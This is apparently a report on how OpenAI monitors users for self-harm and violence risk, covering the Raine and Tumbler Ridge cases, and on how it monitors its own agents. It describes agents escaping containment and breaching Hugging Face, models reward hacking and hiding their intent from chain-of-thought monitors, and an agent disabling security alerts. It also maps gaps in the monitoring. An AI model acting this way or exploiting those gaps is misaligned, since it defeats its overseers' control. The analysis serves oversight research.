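According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system estimated the probability that each message and image contained self-harm content, among other categories. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation.

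These scores measure what a message is about, not how much danger its author is in. Someone describing their recovery from suicidal thoughts may get a high score, and so may a student researching an essay. Such explanations become much less likely when one account gets dozens of high scores and the weekly number rises roughly eightfold. A rule that counted flags per account would have had many to act on, even if it ignored every score below 90%.

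The complaint describes the scoring as real-time, but its passage on monitoring does not explain how the lawyers obtained the scores. OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier as a tool that others can run. If the lawyers ran the messages through it after Adam's death, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not necessarily what its live system flagged.

A photograph Adam sent on the day he died allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, although his earlier messages made its meaning clear. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have taken that context into account by analysing whole conversations for signs of growing distress.

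Tests before release had apparently been reassuring. The lawyers cite OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, which reports that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-question tests but scored 73.5% in tests with longer dialogues. The two sets of tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

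### What the family says OpenAI should have done

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have ended the dangerous conversations, told Adam where to get help or sent the flagged messages to a human reviewer. They note that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books. In their lawsuit, they also ask for age checks, parental controls and a system that automatically ends any conversation about suicide methods, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

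Whether ChatGPT should end such conversations is debatable. The complaint quotes instructions from May 2024 that told the model to give suicidal users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The family says OpenAI did this to keep people using the product. Continuing the conversation is also reasonable because a flat refusal could make a desperate person feel rejected, perhaps with nobody else to talk to. But a model can keep talking to someone while refusing to discuss suicide methods, and a human can read the conversation in the meantime.

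ChatGPT had no way to alert a person that a user was at imminent risk, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert quoted there, doubts that AI understands people well enough to recognise psychological distress and respond appropriately. Her objection is a good reason to involve people in serious cases, but it also applies to any classifier that chooses which cases those people review.

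OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In its filing, OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

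OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Both sides' figures could be correct. If all of the roughly 100 suggestions to seek help came in reply to the 377 flagged messages, ChatGPT responded to about a quarter of those messages with such a suggestion. These suggestions may well help OpenAI's case on causation, but they are less impressive as a response to rising risk, because there is reason to try something else after the same suggestion has failed dozens of times.

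The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case in the coordinated proceeding. In August, the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

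### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life. Another 27 people were injured.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected her account the previous June. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

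About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity, and some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson PC is a law firm that sues OpenAI, but TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) also describes a debate among staff. The plaintiffs claim more specifically that two employees who reviewed the account considered the user a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

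If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI overrode a warning from its own reviewers, much as it had overruled its testers before launching the GPT-4o update.

The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. OpenAI did not discover the shooter's second account until the police released her name. Its system for recognising banned users who return had missed her.

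The ban therefore did little to protect anyone. It blocked one ChatGPT account, and it also left OpenAI unable to see what the user was planning, except through another account it didn't know was hers. A developer that bans someone for apparent violent intent should assume it may never get another warning. It therefore makes sense to decide about a referral at the time of the ban, as OpenAI did, but a wrong decision is also more harmful at that point.

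### The threshold for telling the police

OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Credibility depends on whether the person intends the harm and could carry it out, and imminence depends on how soon it might happen.

Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, because when an attack is hours away there is no time for gentler measures and the police can intervene at once. It works less well as a condition for sharing any information at all. A person who intends violence but has not set a date may be as dangerous as one who has, and police, doctors or family have longer to help. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so even an accurate forecast in June 2025 would have failed a strict test of imminence.

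This doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed legal grounds to do more than talk to her, and she might have reassured them.

O'Leary's letter describes a looser rule, under which a user may qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI says that under the new rule it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company had begun revising its criteria some months before the letter and promised further changes after meeting Canadian ministers in February.

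The plaintiffs say nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Reviewers there may not know which Canadian police officer to call. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. The letter doesn't set a target for how soon a person must read a flagged conversation or give the number of referrals OpenAI makes.

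### Canada's response

Federal ministers called their meeting with OpenAI "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Altman apologised to the town in April, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. In September, after 30 new lawsuits, Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

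The province then sued OpenAI too. It wants compensation, including for the cost of a new school, and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Point.md's *Autoritățile din Columbia Britanică au dat în judecată OpenAI*.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal data in its replies to the shooter, and ordered OpenAI in September to hand over records. Another public body says OpenAI should have disclosed the shooter's conversations. A company could satisfy both bodies, but only with rules that specify who may read a conversation, for what reason, and whom they may tell.

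### Matching the response to the risk

Calling the police is the most drastic of several options, and each has different costs when the flag is wrong.

| Response | What it can achieve | Cost if the person is harmless | Use in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect the conversation | Keeps the model from making things worse | A lost answer, or a feeling of rejection | The Raines say OpenAI never stopped a conversation |
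| Ask a person to review it | Adds context and judgement | A stranger reads private messages | OpenAI did this before the Tumbler Ridge ban |
| Ban the account | Ends access through that account | Loss of a useful service | OpenAI did this, and the user opened another account |
| Alert a parent or chosen contact | Brings in someone who knows the user | Exposure of a secret, possibly to an abusive relative | Parental controls arrived after Adam's death |
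| Refer the user to the police | Allows a visit or an investigation | A frightening visit and perhaps a police record | OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting |

A simple model shows why one threshold can't suit every response. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person will do serious harm, *H* the badness of that harm, *e* the chance that the response prevents it, and *C* the cost of the response to someone harmless. Acting does more good than harm on average if

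*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or equivalently if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *eH*).

Suppose a referral prevents half of the attacks it correctly predicts, and that an unnecessary police visit is a thousandth as bad as a death. OpenAI should then refer anyone who has more than about a 0.2% chance of carrying out an attack that would kill one person. If an unnecessary visit is a tenth as bad as a death, the threshold rises to about 17%. So people who agree on how dangerous a conversation is can still disagree about whether to report it, because they weigh the harm of an unnecessary visit differently.

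*C* is usually small for interrupting a conversation, so a developer can do it on weak evidence. *C* is also fairly small for review by a trained person, which improves the estimate of *p* before anyone takes a more drastic step. If the allegations in the Raine case are accurate, OpenAI had strong and repeated evidence and didn't take even these steps. By this reasoning, that would be a much clearer failure than the decision not to call the police before Tumbler Ridge.

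The formula depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well, because no reviewer can reliably tell a 1 in 500 risk from a 1 in 5,000 risk by reading a chat. Reviewers can still sort cases into rough levels of risk, and a written rule for each level would be more consistent than having a dozen employees debate each case.

The speed of the response should also depend on the type of danger. The flags in Adam's conversations accumulated over months, which left time for a person to read them. On his last night, only an automatic response or a reviewer on duty could have been fast enough.

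### Alerting someone closer than the police

For suicide risk, a relative or friend will often be more useful than a police officer. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them receive safety notifications about their teenagers. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company announced that adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support.

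Letting users choose a contact largely solves the problem of consent, because they decide in advance who may find out. But people in the worst trouble may have nobody to name, or may never turn the feature on. Parental notifications work only if a parent sets up the controls, and an alert could put a child with an abusive parent in more danger.

A recent lawsuit concerns the same gap. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents, who sued OpenAI in October, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026). Two days before LBCI's report, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI over risks to children and other vulnerable users, according to *How State AG Suits Target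 AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

### The harm that wrong reports do

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If OpenAI referred one in 100,000 of them to the police each year, it would make 9,000 reports. Even if one report in 100 concerned someone planning violence, a high share given how rare such people are, the other 8,910 would not.

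Some of these people would get a short, polite visit. Others could lose a job or come to the attention of immigration authorities. An armed officer arriving unannounced can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis, especially if the officer has heard only that a computer flagged a violent message. Police also have limited time, and thousands of poor leads could keep them from following up on the few good ones.

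A reporting policy may also change the behaviour of users who are never reported. A teenager who expects ChatGPT to tell someone may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to it. Talking to a friend or a doctor instead would be an improvement, but staying silent would remove a chance to help. The formula above leaves out this effect because it comes from the policy itself and not from any particular report.

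OpenAI has treated suicide and violence differently, partly for this reason. In August 2025 it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to a summary of *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. This is a sensible default, since a suicidal person is mainly a danger to themselves and may need care more than policing. The decision is harder when someone is about to die and no relative or other contact is available.

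The civil-liberties objection applies even if the system makes no mistakes. People tell chatbots things they would not put in an email, and a system that searches all their conversations for signs of violence could later search for other things. For example, a government could ask for reports of planned protests as well as planned shootings. Narrow written criteria, a human decision before each referral and published counts of referrals would reduce this danger. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to working on transparency about its reports to the police, but not to publishing any particular number.

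### Whether a developer has a duty to warn

In November 2026, OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, as it does books and video games. The free-speech argument seems better suited to complaints about what ChatGPT wrote than to complaints about the decision not to alert the police.

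Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the school shooting, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. California courts have held that therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, and Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

The comparison with a therapist is imperfect for practical as well as legal reasons. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger who may be joking or writing a story. OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of users rather than dozens of patients. But it chose to offer a product that people confide in, and it already employed people to judge whether its users were dangerous.

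The courts' answer could affect how much developers monitor. If a company becomes liable only because its system flagged a conversation, the easiest way to limit its liability is to flag fewer. If it risks a lawsuit for every failure to report but none for wrongful reports, it will report almost everything to the police. A duty to operate a reasonable system of detection and review would avoid both incentives better than a duty triggered by a flag, although courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

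On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations under seal, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She ordered largely unredacted versions of the complaints made public by 8 December, with instructions for making weapons removed. The two sides must still negotiate redactions to the complete logs. OpenAI had argued that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation, but the RCMP took no position in court. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental-health problems a central issue in the cases, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

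The logs will help show whether OpenAI's reviewers misread this user, but not whether the threshold was wrong in general, because everyone who reads them will know what the user later did. To judge the threshold, an independent reviewer would need to examine the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content around June 2025 but didn't refer, and find out how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

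## OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in 2026

OpenAI monitors its own models, as well as its users, for misconduct. This matters most when a model works as an agent, because an agent can delete files, copy passwords or attack another company's computers while nobody is watching. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI already had monitors for this kind of misconduct but was not running them on that test.

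### Coverage of 99.9% in March

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored more than 99.9% of its staff's coding-agent traffic. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and OpenAI sent the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said this was mainly because the agents were too eager to finish the task, and that it had found no sabotage or scheming.

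The 99.9% figure measures how much traffic the monitor reads, not how much misconduct it misses in that traffic. If a monitor reads 99.9% of the traffic and recognises 60% of the misconduct in it, it catches 59.9% of all misconduct. Reading the remaining 0.1% would raise that to 60%. The uncovered traffic may still deserve attention because it came mostly from custom and local setups, where agents may have unusual permissions.

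OpenAI did not publish a miss rate, but it said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, along with others. Applied to these reports, the capture-recapture formula used to count fish and hidden campaigns gives an estimate of zero missed cases. That estimate is surely too low, because the cases employees notice are probably also easier for a monitor to catch.

If GPT-5.4 had a hidden aim, a monitor built from the same model might share that aim and fail to report it. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this concern and said they checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models. They still preferred to rely mainly on their most capable models, because the misconduct they were seeing came from agents fixated on completing a task. That preference seems right for the failures they knew about, but it is less reassuring about a model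 that conceals its aims.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July agents, which ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news article *OpenAI*, they escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they also reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

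The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to a technical report it later published. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi writes that the breach was serious enough that someone reported it to the authorities before either company understood what was happening.

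This is compatible with the 99.9% coverage that OpenAI had reported in March, because that figure applied to coding work by staff and did not include an evaluation. A developer can monitor nearly all the traffic it chooses to count while leaving its most dangerous work unmonitored.

Hacking tests are also harder to monitor than ordinary programming, where an agent probing another computer for weaknesses is alarming in itself. In a hacking test, such probing is part of the assignment, so the monitor needs the test's rules to determine whether the agent may attack that particular computer.

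The number of agents involved made the July case even harder to monitor. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part and that they coordinated their work. A reviewer reading one agent's transcript would have seen only a small part of the operation, much as an output classifier processing one request would have covered only a small part of the espionage campaign.

Shortly before it disclosed the incident, OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model that its staff had been using and that repeatedly tried to get around restrictions. OpenAI had taken the model offline while it built new safeguards. An OpenAI employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* thought it a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular internal system even though this hindered its own research. Thezvi also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found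 that another developer's model, Claude Mythos Preview, attempted to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

He argues that better safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers need to fix the training that produces this behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to do. He is right that a monitor does not reduce the number of attempts. But if nobody knows how to fix the training, that is also a reason to want good monitors in the meantime.

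### The August expansion and the outside review

OpenAI first responded by pausing the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It let jobs resume after assessing each one. By 18 August it had extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools.

Help Net Security reports that the added monitoring increased the computing cost of the monitored work by an estimated 20%. Anthropic's latest classifiers against weapons requests add about 1%. The difference makes sense because a model may have to read a long series of steps and work out what an agent was allowed to do before it can recognize misconduct.

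OpenAI also set a rule that when its safety, security and research teams are alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they should pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule rightly makes pausing the default, because losing some research time to a false alarm is better than risking another company's data.

In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety non-profit, reported that coverage before this expansion had been lower than believed. They found that the system could monitor only an estimated 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found that about 10% of the coding traffic in scope may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according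 to Diario TI.

If the 10% figure is correct, the unreviewed share may have been about 100 times what OpenAI had reported in March, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same traffic. OpenAI had no obvious way to notice, because a monitor can't flag sessions it never receives. The company could have counted its agents' sessions independently of the monitor and compared that total with the number the monitor reviewed, which takes few resources.

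The review was a pilot, and each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reviewers have not verified the repairs. Diario TI notes that METR first wrote that OpenAI had fixed everything, then corrected this a week later because one repair was still under way. METR will review OpenAI's monitoring again under an agreement for embedded assessors announced in the autumn, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

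### From a probe to a person

On 29 October, OpenAI published its fullest description of the expanded system, which works in stages, like Anthropic's classifiers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe the sequence.

1. Probe: simple classifiers, similar to the probe in Anthropic's system, look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI sets them to flag generously, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they do not flag.
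2. Review: another model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its use of tools, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. Investigate: an agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the whole history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
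4. Compare: for sensitive work, a further automated investigation checks the transcript against network logs, other system records and past incidents.
5. Alert: the security investigator decides whether to call a person, who can examine the affected systems and contain the problem. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

The comparison with network logs matters because a transcript can be inaccurate or incomplete. In the espionage campaign, Claude claimed break-ins that had not happened. An agent might also omit a connection it made, which the network log would show.

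OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewing model, bypassing the probes. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window. An agent can work for hours within one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

### What the random sample can reveal

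OpenAI added the random 5% because it is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The sample also gives it a way to estimate how much they miss. If the reviewing model finds *k* real cases in the sample, the best estimate for all the unflagged activity is

missed cases ≈ *k* / 0.05 = 20*k*

If the reviewing model finds three cases that the probes missed, that would suggest about 60 missed cases in total, though the number could easily be anywhere from 12 to 175. If it finds none, OpenAI can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probes missed fewer than about 60. The estimate excludes cases that the reviewing model also fails to recognise.

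Sampling can catch prolonged misconduct directly. Suppose the probes overlook *n* separate stretches of an agent's misconduct, and each stretch has an independent 5% chance of selection. The chance that the reviewing model sees at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^*n*

This probability is 5% for one stretch, 64% for 20 and about 95% for 60. Random checks would therefore be quite likely to expose an operation that lasts for days, like the one in July, but they offer little protection against a single destructive command.

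OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company published no detection rates.

OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that findings from its own researchers' work may not hold in other settings. Changes in users and tasks also complicate comparisons between models. If flags fall by half after a new model arrives, the model may behave better, or staff may have given it easier jobs. OpenAI now has other agents search for ways to provoke serious misbehaviour, which also lets it check whether its safeguards detect that misbehaviour.

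### Replaying the July incident

To see whether the new system would have helped in July, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents with the current monitors running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to intervene.

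This result is useful, but it comes from OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. OpenAI built the expanded system after studying the July attack, and it tests its monitors on recorded incidents, so the attack was an unusually easy case for them. A fairer test would use an incident that OpenAI had not seen when it built the system.

A replay also shows only whether an alert would have gone out, not whether the person who received it would have understood it and acted. That would depend partly on the number of false alarms that day, because a correct alert gets more attention in a list of five than in a list of 500.

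### The September training run

A real case followed on Sunday 20 September, when a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no connection, and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Unlike the replay, this case involved a live model and staff who had no warning, so it is the best available evidence that the system can catch something serious.

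According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, staff were unsure whether it should stop, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The August rule seems to have applied to this run, in which case the team should have paused it within 30 minutes, about a fifth of the time they took.

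OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened containment, and resumed on 1 October.

### Alerts at night

Only the most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from doing the same everywhere.

| Monitored activity | First automated check | When people receive urgent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced training runs | Reviewing model | At any hour |
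| Other research work, including evaluations | Probes, plus a random 5% of what they pass | In working hours |
| Staff's use of Codex | Reviewing model | Alerts switched off |

When alerts are on, the high-priority ones usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

Round-the-clock alerts are hard to sustain because even a low false-alarm rate can wake people often. If OpenAI's agents completed 100,000 sessions a day, a third of them at night, and the whole chain of checks wrongly alerted a person to one session in 10,000, someone would have to get up for a false alarm about three times a night. Reducing this to once a week would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 233,000.

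The restriction weakens the result of the replay. The July agents were taking an evaluation, and under the October arrangements an alert about an evaluation would summon someone only during working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the margin OpenAI reported. An automatic pause would solve this, and some critical alerts trigger one. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

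It is more surprising that alerts are off for Codex, since OpenAI's employees can give agents access to Slack, code and internal systems. A user told one such agent not to send Slack messages, and it disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. In March, OpenAI had promised that a human would review severe cases in this kind of traffic within 30 minutes. Staff may still read the flagged cases from a queue, but that is a much weaker safeguard at night, when they may not be checking it.

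### Stopping a run within 35 seconds

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central stop control called Control Room. It included the system in a wider account of its safeguards on 18 November. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, summarises that account.

Every research job that uses a model must get an identification number from Control Room. The job sends this number with each request for more output, and the software running the model checks with Control Room before responding. If a monitor or researcher has ordered the job to stop, the software rejects the job's requests to every model it uses.

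OpenAI says output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company is trying to remove this delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of rechecking them for each request. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). That is the safer choice, though an outage would halt research across the company.

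OpenAI put the stop control in the software that runs the models because researchers write their own experiments and change them often. If each experiment had to contain its own stop control, some of the controls would not work. The software that runs the models has only a few versions, so engineers can check them all.

The time an agent has to do damage is roughly

detection time + decision time + shutdown time

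and Control Room shortens only the last of these. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about 90 actions in the 15 minutes before a flag like September's. It would take another 900 during two and a half hours of confusion, and three or four in 35 seconds. If a monitor orders the stop itself, the confusion disappears and the 15 minutes become the largest part of what remains.

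Stopping the model also may not stop everything it has started. The research job may keep running after it loses access to the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If an agent has already launched a program that copies files, someone may have to end that program separately. OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were mistakes.

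Control Room covers research only. OpenAI says the systems that serve its customers are more centralised and already have ways to take a model down.

### When a customer runs the agent

OpenAI has adapted its agent monitoring for some external use, with much narrower coverage. It applies to models above the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, such as Astra, and only when they use tools. For companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, the monitoring covers requests that use tools through the Responses API, but not requests through the Chat Completions interface.

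Suppose the cleaning shop asks an agent built on Astra to order new stock. OpenAI's monitors cover the session if the agent works with tools and the shop's software uses the Responses API, but not if the software uses Chat Completions. They also wouldn't cover a shop chatbot that only answers questions, although OpenAI's separate misuse checks may still apply.

The response to a flag also differs. OpenAI's staff do not routinely see flagged cases from customers. NDTV Profit reports that the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, where the product supports it. Business customers can also have an automatic message sent to their own security team.

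One good reason to send the case to the customer is that the customer usually knows best what the agent was allowed to do. If the shop's agent orders 4,000 bottles of bleach, the owner can tell at once whether that is a mistake. Sending the case to the customer also keeps OpenAI's employees from reading the shop's business records. But the shop may have no security team, and its owner may be asleep. OpenAI may also be slower to recognise a fault that appears once at each of 50 customers, because none of its reviewers routinely sees those cases together.

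The monitoring complies with zero data retention, which can limit its context. Inside OpenAI, the investigating agent can review everything an agent has done. If OpenAI has not stored a customer's earlier sessions, though, an investigator may see that an agent is emailing a spreadsheet today but not that it took the spreadsheet from a restricted folder last week. Customers with the most confidential data are the most likely to want zero data retention, so the monitor may have the least context for the customers a leak would harm most.

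### Why the monitors read the chain of thought

Many of these checks depend on models writing down what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models planning to cheat on a programming task often stated this outright in their reasoning, sometimes in phrases such as "Let's hack". A second model could read this reasoning and flag the misconduct. Judging the finished work alone is impractical for a person faced with 10,000 lines of complicated code.

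An agent's reasoning also helps to distinguish mistakes from misconduct. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misread its instructions or deliberately removed evidence, and the action looks the same in both cases.

OpenAI tried punishing models in training whenever their reasoning revealed bad intentions, but this did not stop most of the misconduct. The models learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning and went on cheating. The company concluded that developers should not put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if that leaves some of it unfit to show to users.

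This is why, in the October system, OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data when a monitor flags misconduct during training. The monitors also run separately from the training, which doesn't wait for them. As a result, a model may keep a reward it earned by cheating and learn to cheat again. OpenAI's September guidelines address this by having graders penalise attempts to exploit a test without seeing the model's chain of thought, The Indian Express reports. The graders therefore can't penalise the model for what it admits there.

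The separation isn't complete, because OpenAI also uses the number of flags to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. If researchers kept changing the training until the flags went away, they would favour models that trigger fewer flags, either because those models behave better or because they write less down. This pressure is weaker than a direct penalty on each example, but it works in the same direction.

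Developers can also put pressure on chains of thought by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded them during some of its training, and shared a draft of its investigation with Redwood Research. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* welcomes the publication but expresses concern about what will happen if AI companies cannot reliably prevent such errors before they affect several advanced models.

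The chain of thought may become less informative even without such errors. OpenAI said in October that advanced models, including Astra, had gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. In November, it said it was measuring "monitorability" during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI is also studying what affects it. These measurements should give some useful warning if written reasoning becomes a worse guide, provided the company is willing to delay a model that scores badly.

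OpenAI's system is partly protected against such a decline because the probes read activations instead of words, and the comparison with network logs relies on evidence that the model did not write. But the comparison comes late, so if an agent's reasoning sounds innocent and the reviewing model passes it, nobody checks its transcript against the logs. OpenAI could address this by sending a random share of sessions straight to that comparison, much as it already sends 5% of unflagged activity past the probes.

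## Checking that the model served is the model tested

Safety tests and monitoring results describe a named model, such as Astra or Claude Sonnet 4.5, running on particular software with particular settings. The answers users get also depend on the servers, which can change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults in the company's servers made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although it had not replaced any of the affected models.

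### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic rolled out the fix between 4 and 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus, 25 August–2 September for Sonnet | Not given |
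| The most probable word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Not given |

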